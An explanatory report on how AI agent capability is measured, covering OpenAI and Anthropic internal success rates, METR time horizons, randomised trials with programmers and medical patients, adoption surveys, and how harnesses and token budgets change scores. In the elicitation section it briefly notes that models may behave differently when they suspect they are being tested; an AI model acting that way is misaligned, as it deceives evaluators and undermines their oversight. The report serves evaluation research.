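Success depends more on the type of task than on its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users. This 54-point gap compares with a drop of 11 points when the length of the job doubles. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as agents failing 75% of the time. That is harsh, because OpenAI measures completion without human help, so an agent that needed one hint counts as failing even though it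 may have saved its user an afternoon.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". Its earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The two statements are compatible because the announcement allows for human direction and doesn't give a success rate. But a manager planning a week's work around the "intern" should use the October figures.

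The mix of delegated tasks also changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain some of the improvement, and in principle could explain all of it. Suppose that in both months agents succeeded at 60% of routine jobs and 10% of awkward ones. If the share of routine jobs rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who come to trust agents may also give them harder jobs, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the task mix by running October's agents on a sample of March's jobs.

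Anthropic publishes a different figure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. To lead a task, Claude must complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so this measure allows help that OpenAI's excludes. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, as The Rundown AI points out. Readers therefore can't use the 26% and the 46% to compare the two companies.

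### Whether benchmark estimates are 33 times too high

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that company records discredit the benchmark trend. He compares horizons at 80% success and finds that the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which he takes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. He also says the gap is growing every month.

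Naam's ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The crude curve through OpenAI's two bands gives 16 minutes, so his figure for OpenAI looks about right.

The benchmark side of the comparison is less direct. METR doesn't measure every release, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. His ratios imply horizons of six or seven hours for models matched to those in the company records. That is plausible, because METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours if 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter.

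Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. This estimate is close to METR's 27 hours only by coincidence, since METR's figure is for 50% success and Naam's is for 80%. By the same conversion, 26.7 hours is about four to six times too high for the best public models. The ratios of 133 and 177 therefore deserve much less weight than those of 33 and 41.

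Even those two ratios compare unlike quantities. METR times outsiders who are new to the code. OpenAI's bands are estimates of human effort, and if they reflect how long the company's own researchers would take, OpenAI would record a much shorter time than METR for the same job. The contractors in METR's experiment took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Adjusting for a difference of that size would reduce the 33-fold gap to roughly twofold to sevenfold, without any change in what the agents can do.

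The standard for success also differs. A program scores METR's tasks. At OpenAI, an agent must finish without human intervention. That standard is strict if a researcher interrupts only to add an idea, and lenient if nobody checks the result closely. Changing the judge can have a large effect on its own, as METR's study of open-source maintainers showed.

Real jobs also include some that no agent could finish, because the request is contradictory, a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections that critics have raised. They matter far more at 80% than at 50%. Take an agent with a 27-hour horizon whose success falls with length as GPT-5's did, and suppose that 15% of its jobs are impossible whatever their length:

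| | All jobs possible | 15% of jobs impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 27 hours | 17 hours |
| 80% horizon | 4.9 hours | 54 minutes |

If about 15% of an agent's jobs are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it is that reliable only on short jobs. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. A modest share of impossible jobs could therefore explain much of Naam's ratio, and also why OpenAI's 80% horizon stagnated while its 50% horizon grew. Whether these failures should count against the agent depends on their cause. They should if the request was vague, because a good colleague would have asked about it, but not if the idea could never have worked.

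Researchers' choices about what to delegate add a bias of uncertain direction. Researchers presumably give agents the jobs they expect to go well, which inflates the recorded success rate. The true gap between benchmarks and all research work would then be larger than Naam's ratios. But a researcher may also do an easy ten-minute job themselves because explaining it would take longer. The short jobs that agents get may then be unusually awkward, which would lower the 80% horizon in particular.

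At 50% success, where the data are better, METR's best figure is about 12 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's records. The difference between how long newcomers and insiders take could explain most of that gap. Naam's ratios don't establish that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33, though he is right that a METR horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job an agent will dependably finish in a real office, and company records are a valuable check. METR could run a fairer test by timing its outside professionals on a sample of OpenAI's delegated jobs, then having the same agents attempt each job several times.

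### Large effects from undependable agents

Agents that are dependable only on jobs of ten or fifteen minutes may still speed up AI development considerably. METR staff examined Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

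The two findings are compatible because a researcher can often afford an agent's failures. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of finishing a three-hour job, and a researcher spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking. If the researcher redoes every failure by hand, the average job takes 117 minutes instead of 180, so the work goes about 1.5 times as fast. Many experiments are optional, however, and a researcher who simply drops the failures pays about 43 minutes of attention for each success, which is four times as fast. (A customer-service desk can't drop the callers whom its agent fails, which is why pass^k matters more there.)

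Agents can also work in parallel. At OpenAI, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI, and over two thirds of the researchers typically had four or more agents running at once at the busiest point of the day. The median researcher's usage would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. These figures measure activity, and the researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. Still, in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

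In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI really has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computation. If computation grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, and Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the effect of extra labour grows with its square root, so labour must increase 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3). Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff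 informally report a speed-up of about 12.

That chain of reasoning magnifies any error in its starting point, the doubling, which is uncertain. METR based it largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. If 1.4 is right and AI caused all of the acceleration, Cotra's method implies that labour increased only about threefold, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder.

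The index is also a collection of benchmarks. METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) doesn't mention this restriction when it says that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. If benchmark scores are rising faster than performance on messy work, as Naam believes, Anthropic's models may be improving less quickly at the work its researchers still do themselves.

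## Trials with human users and surveys of adoption

The success rates that AI companies record in their own laboratories do not show how the same staff would have done without the agents. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which people or jobs get the AI system, then compare the results with and without it. Since only chance separates the two groups, a difference too large to be luck must come from having the system.

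A benchmark can't show whether people do better with an AI system than without it, because it has no comparison group working without the system and usually no user. A user decides whether to consult the system, what to tell it, which answers to believe and how long to spend checking them. The user also has other ways to do the task. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly adds nothing for people who would have found those answers anyway, and it can harm people who trust it on the other 10%.

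### Programmers who expected to be faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed tasks they wanted to do on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

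Jobs took programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, they had predicted 76 minutes with it and believed after the trial that it had taken 80, but it actually took 119. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

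The programmers were reasonable judges of their work in general. Their forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Their mistake was specifically about AI, and months of use didn't correct it.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and they complained that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that comes with years on a project.

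These conditions limit how far the result applies. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending the finding to new projects or unfamiliar code. They cite an earlier experiment in which AI cut the time by 56%, but the task was to write a very basic web server. The trial is also dated, since its models are many releases old.

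### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per job by 18% for the returning programmers (the interval runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

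METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some programmers and tasks are missing from them. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

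This biases the estimate downward. Take a programmer with 100 jobs of equal length, and suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The true average saving is 23%, but the trial measures 16% if the programmer holds back half of the 40, and 5% if the programmer holds back all of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the rule.

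It is harder to tell which way other faults bias the result. Some programmers left jobs unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those jobs. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long the first job had taken. Some chose different work because agents were good at it. An hour saved on a job that nobody would otherwise have done is worth less than it appears.

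METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound. Its *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the data suggest "material acceleration", but the trial's intervals are too wide to establish that. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6%, but it uses assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high. The refusals themselves don't prove a large speed-up, because the first group of programmers also believed that AI had made them faster, and some people may prefer work that takes less effort. AI probably saved these programmers time by late 2025, but nobody knows how much.

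METR is considering several redesigns, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same task would stop programmers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would be less realistic than having them do their own work. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent that choice, but it would drive away even more of the people who refuse to work without AI.

### Patients who did worse than the model

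In the programming trials, METR could not say how well the AI would have done alone. A medical trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), measured both the AI alone and people using it. It gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which they had symptoms at home and had to decide what to do. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

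The Oxford-led team randomly assigned people to four groups, with 600 responses in each. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

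| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell about 26 points between the scenario and the conversation, because participants left things out or the model misunderstood them. When the team read 30 conversations closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Accuracy fell at least another 34 points after the model had mentioned a right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while 39% of the conditions participants finally listed were correct, so participants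 chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The 60-point gap probably exaggerates the harm, because the scoring favoured answers that listed many conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. For the choice of care, which allowed only one answer, the models alone were right in 56.3% of cases and people using them in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. So the models did not help people choose the right care, but there is no sign that they made the choice worse.

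Tests without human users would have missed the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. The team also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but did poorly on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as τ-bench, which also use language models to simulate customers.

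Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and their participants were not frightened or in pain. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but don't know whether patients would benefit. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a model that asked good questions might recover much of the first loss. Shorter lists and firmer advice might reduce the second loss. Doctors have a similar difficulty using models. In earlier work that the team cites, physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and worse than the model alone.

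### Thousands of workplace tasks

Ten scenarios are weak evidence about the rest of the economy. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers more of it, using 6,648 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. The team, based at MIT, turned the tasks into short written assignments and gave them to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with experience of the occupation provided 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written the answers. The study measures how often a worker thinks a manager would accept the output. Because it did not compare work done with AI to work done without it, it cannot show what AI adds.

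A score of 7 means "minimally sufficient", so the answer is usable without edits and meets the task's minimum requirements. A score of 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a score of 9 exceeds it. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Fortune headlined its article on an earlier version "Most of the time AI is still just 'minimally sufficient'". In the current version, that description fits only the roughly 10% of answers that scored exactly 7. The 40% that scored below 7 and needed editing or redoing are the larger problem for an employer.

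Even that 40% can't be compared with a human figure, because the raters did not score any human work. Maintainers who reviewed code for METR rejected about a third of the human-written patches as well.

The study's title refers to two ways in which AI might improve. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each better model nearly always succeeds at a band of tasks where the previous one nearly always failed, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, success falls gently, and each new model does somewhat better at everything. In the MIT data, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate from 60% to about 53%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimate from METR's original data, the same change would lower it from 60% to 34%.

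Newer models raised success rates in the MIT study by about the same amount at every task length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The team also calculates that the models' time horizon doubles every 2.7 months. However, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a two-point improvement is enough to double the horizon. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate. At 80% success, the horizon never exceeded about five minutes.

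It is unclear why the two curves differ so much. Mertens and colleagues suspect the kind of task, since METR's tasks, unlike theirs, mostly have one right answer. They rule out errors in the reported task lengths as the main cause, because the typical error would have to be more than fivefold. Their study's design may be another cause. Each assignment was about 150 words long and contained everything the model needed, and the answer could be no longer than 700 words. A tenth of the tasks would take a worker 25 hours or more, but much of that time presumably goes on finding information, handling files and talking to people, none of which the study required. Agents did far worse when they had to deliver finished freelance projects for the Remote Labor Index.

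If the trend continues, the best models will do most of these tasks to the minimum standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because they expect growth in computation to slow. The actual rate could be higher, since the newest model in their data is more than a year old and METR has measured faster progress since.

### What adoption surveys count

Surveys of AI adoption report figures from 16% to almost 90%, so they are a less direct check on usable capabilities than they seem, even though people presumably use what works. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025. More recent figures come from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Gallup, and ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*, which covers McKinsey's annual survey of companies.

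| Survey | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census Bureau | The same | Reported December 2026 | 25% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses language models | November 2025 | 54% |
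| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses any AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI daily | August 2026 | 16% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
| McKinsey | Organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function | 2026 | Almost 90% |

Most of the spread comes from what each survey counts. Imagine a town with 99 two-person shops that don't use AI and one company of 300 people that does. Only 1% of the town's businesses use AI, but 60% of its workers work for a business that does. The American economy is similarly lopsided. According to Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms and employ 56% of the workforce.

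Survey wording also affects reported adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", and with the change, reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A forecaster who joined the two series would see a large increase that came mostly from the new question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of businesses respond, so the results also depend on how well the Bureau corrects for nonresponse.

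These figures count users and don't measure how often AI succeeds at a task. A manager who asks a chatbot to polish one email a fortnight counts as a user, and so does a company that runs its customer service on agents. Most people surveyed say AI helps. In Gallup's May 2026 data, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI reported a positive effect on their productivity, as did eight in ten respondents in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Such reports can be wrong, since METR's programmers would also have said in 2025 that AI was helping them, when it was slowing them down.

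### Whether low use means low capability

Profit gains look small given how widely organisations use AI. ITPro quotes a McKinsey partner who says that only 37% of organisations report any positive contribution from AI to operating profit, and FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* describes little change from the year before. Profits from AI could still have grown, since the companies in that 37% could be earning much more from it than they did.

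*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Bonney and colleagues, finds that 57% of the businesses that use AI do so in three or fewer functions, and that 66% use it only to assist with tasks that people still do. It also reports that AI led to job cuts at only 2% of firms. Sceptics can argue from these figures that AI isn't dependable enough to do more, since employers would use it this way if they had to check everything it did.

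Others blame slow reorganisation. Finishing a report in half the time doesn't raise profits if the report then waits a week for approval. ITPro cites an Accenture report which found that companies had introduced AI faster than they had changed their processes. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on Census data, says that most businesses using AI had made no operational changes to support it.

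Cost, law and habit also limit adoption, though not for every business. FM magazine reports that running costs limit the use of AI at several companies in McKinsey's survey. But among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI, the NC Department of Commerce found that only 7% gave cost as a reason. About 22% mentioned privacy or security, and about 22% mentioned a lack of knowledge. The most common answer, at 63%, was that AI was not applicable to their business. That may be true for some of them, but others may say so because they haven't seen AI do work they need, such as accounting.

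Differences in AI use between large and small firms suggest that capability is not the only limit on adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer. Both can buy the same models, and a small firm's invoices are no harder for those models to read. However, part of the gap arises because a large firm is more likely to have at least one department that uses AI.

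If many businesses were trying AI and giving up, use would fall short of what businesses had predicted. It did in 2023, when TechInformed reports that businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%. But in the latest Census data, use is 2.3 points above the prediction from six months earlier. Job cuts have been less common than expected. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported a year later that it had.

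## Experiments showing that scores can understate capability

In the Oxford medical trial, patients got much less help from the language models than the models could provide. Professional testers can also fail to elicit what a model can do. An agent that solves a task honestly on a sound test has shown that it can do the task, but an agent may fail because the prompt was unclear, a necessary tool was missing, or the harness stopped it before it finished. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do with better elicitation. Overly strict tests also lower scores, but better elicitation doesn't fix that. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

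To find out how much capability a test missed, researchers can keep the model fixed and change one condition, such as the harness, the number of attempts or the amount of computation.

### The same model in a different harness

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A Princeton team that runs a public leaderboard tested Claude Opus 4.5 on it with the team's own harness, CORE-Agent. About a week later, the team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Nicholas Carlini had got far better results from the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* give these figures for the hardest version of the test:

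| Model | Harness | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | The leaderboard's general-purpose agent | 33.3% | $127 |
| Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |
| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 62.2% | $68 |
| Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 |

Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high in Claude Code as in CORE-Agent, at about half the cost. Someone who compared Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent with Opus 4.1 in Claude Code would have concluded that the newer model was no better. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Code's advantage grew when the team corrected a few grading errors by hand, and the team then declared the benchmark solved.

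Other harness experiments have found smaller effects. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Settings also affect scores when no agent is involved. The Decoder reports that one model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a question-answering test that needs no tools, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

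These results suggest that METR's time horizons may also be too low, because METR measures them with its own general-purpose harnesses. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that these harnesses are almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that METR's chart therefore misses much of the recent progress. But METR (2026) had already compared them and found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex. When it resampled its results many times, Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in METR's harness in only 14.5%. METR's horizons have wide margins of error, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have revealed an effect as large as the one on CORE-Bench.

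Whether Claude Code outperforms another harness, and by how much, depends on the task and the other harness. METR also points out that people mostly use products like Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it proceeds, whereas its tests run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many of METR's runs by offering further help, though there was no user to respond.

### More computation at answer time

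A model that writes more tokens can plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AISI, measured how much this helps. They tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, raising the token budget well above what published tests usually allow. The harness summarised earlier work when the context filled up, and it let the model submit answers repeatedly.

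| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Increase in budget | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10-fold | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78-fold | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4-fold | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9-fold | 0.3 points |
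| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625-fold | 0.3 points |

The gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these two benchmarks improves by about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, even a 625-fold increase barely improved performance. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of 11 points either way.

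The effect is clearest in hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

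Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run of each task with the time the task takes a skilled human, and found that a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

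The token budget greatly affects estimated time horizons. AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% horizon on hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is rough because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which AISI says takes 12 hours. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the upward trend in horizons over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the small budget, as AISI had estimated earlier, they would double about every 2.9 months at the large one.

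Several experiments found little or no benefit from a larger budget. METR quadrupled Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one unnamed model regularly used up its tokens on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, yet gained almost nothing from a much larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found gains for other models on Cybench, but no meaningful improvement from extra spending on a benchmark of defensive security work. The age of the models may explain part of the difference. AISI says that extra budget rarely changed its results until November 2025, because earlier models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from errors.

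Evaluators have to raise the token budget and see whether the score keeps rising, because no standard multiplier can correct a score obtained on a low budget. If the score has levelled off, more tokens alone probably won't raise it, though a different harness still might.

### Improvements measured in training computation

Developers can also improve a finished model with a little further training, often called fine-tuning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the benefit of fine-tuning and of better prompts, tools and harnesses on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C performs as well after an improvement as an unimproved model trained with a larger amount C′, the gain is C′/C.

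"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reports that most of the post-training improvements it covers were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training computation, and some more than a 20-fold increase. In one, called Toolformer, researchers fine-tuned a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, which took about 0.1% of the computation used for its original training. The model then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Encouraging a model to think step by step was worth more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks.

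Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They relied on the papers that introduced each technique, so their sample probably favours techniques that worked, and they had little confidence in any single figure. The gains were also often limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3 at arithmetic because it had a calculator, but a calculator does not help with writing.

The estimates are now mainly of historical interest because current models already reason step by step and use tools when they go on sale. Anyone who multiplied these models' training computation by five would count many of the same improvements twice. Training a frontier model is still expensive, but improving one afterwards can be cheap enough for many groups to try. This is why Davidson and colleagues suggested that safeguards start somewhat below the level of ability that people consider dangerous.

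### What experts can extract and what users get

An office manager choosing an AI system could fairly object that these experiments measure what specialists can extract from a model, and that ordinary staff won't rewrite the harness or buy 50 million tokens for each question. McFadyen and colleagues' method strengthens this objection, because they counted a run as a success if any submitted answer was right, even when the model had no way to identify it. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

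The table below shows how much their results depend on this choice. Each figure is an average over the same six models, and the last two columns use the same total number of tokens. The first column is approximate because it comes from subtracting the reported gain from repeated answers.

| Benchmark | First answer is right | Any answer in one long run is right | Any answer in ten shorter runs is right |
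|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24% | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench (score above the median) | 36% | 50% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55% | 66% | 72% |
| FrontierMath | 56% | 63% | 65% |

A student who asks one question from Humanity's Last Exam and can't judge the reply should expect a correct answer about 24% of the time. A specialist who can recognise the right answer when it appears could get 61% from the same models. Both figures are valid, but the first measures how often the models will help someone like the student, while the second measures how often they can produce the right answer at all.

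Specialists and hackers have an advantage over patients because they can check a model's output. A hacker can see immediately whether an attack has worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25.2 points when the harness reported to the model whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it didn't.

However, ordinary users can sometimes achieve good elicitation. Claude Code is a commercial product, and using it made the CORE-Bench run cheaper. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. As prices fall, more customers will be able to afford elicitation that only a well-funded evaluator would pay for today.

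Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent spends its whole budget on every attempt and succeeds 10% of the time with $1, 50% with $3 and 60% with $10. Each success then costs $10, $6 and about $17 respectively. A business would choose the $3 budget, even though the agent succeeds more often with $10. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent can do at all has to pay for the $10 budget, and probably a larger one.

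### Reporting the effort behind a score

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability, without a description of how the testers elicited it, is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR in which better elicitation made a much larger difference on some agent tasks than switching model versions. A reader therefore needs to know the harness, the token and time limits, the number of attempts, and whether the agent received feedback. A curve of the score against the budget is better still, because it shows whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

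Outside evaluators can't always establish the details of elicitation themselves. For its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it. Elicitation can also go too far. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model can turn into tuning it to the test, in which case the score may not carry over to other work.

A careful test at release can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The first CORE-Bench result for Opus 4.5 was out of date after about a week. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, software environments and token limits for its runs of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Its page for the benchmark now leaves the older results out of the default graph. Some of the increase in scores may have come from repairs to the environments, but a buyer or regulator relying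 on the old scores would have underestimated the models either way.

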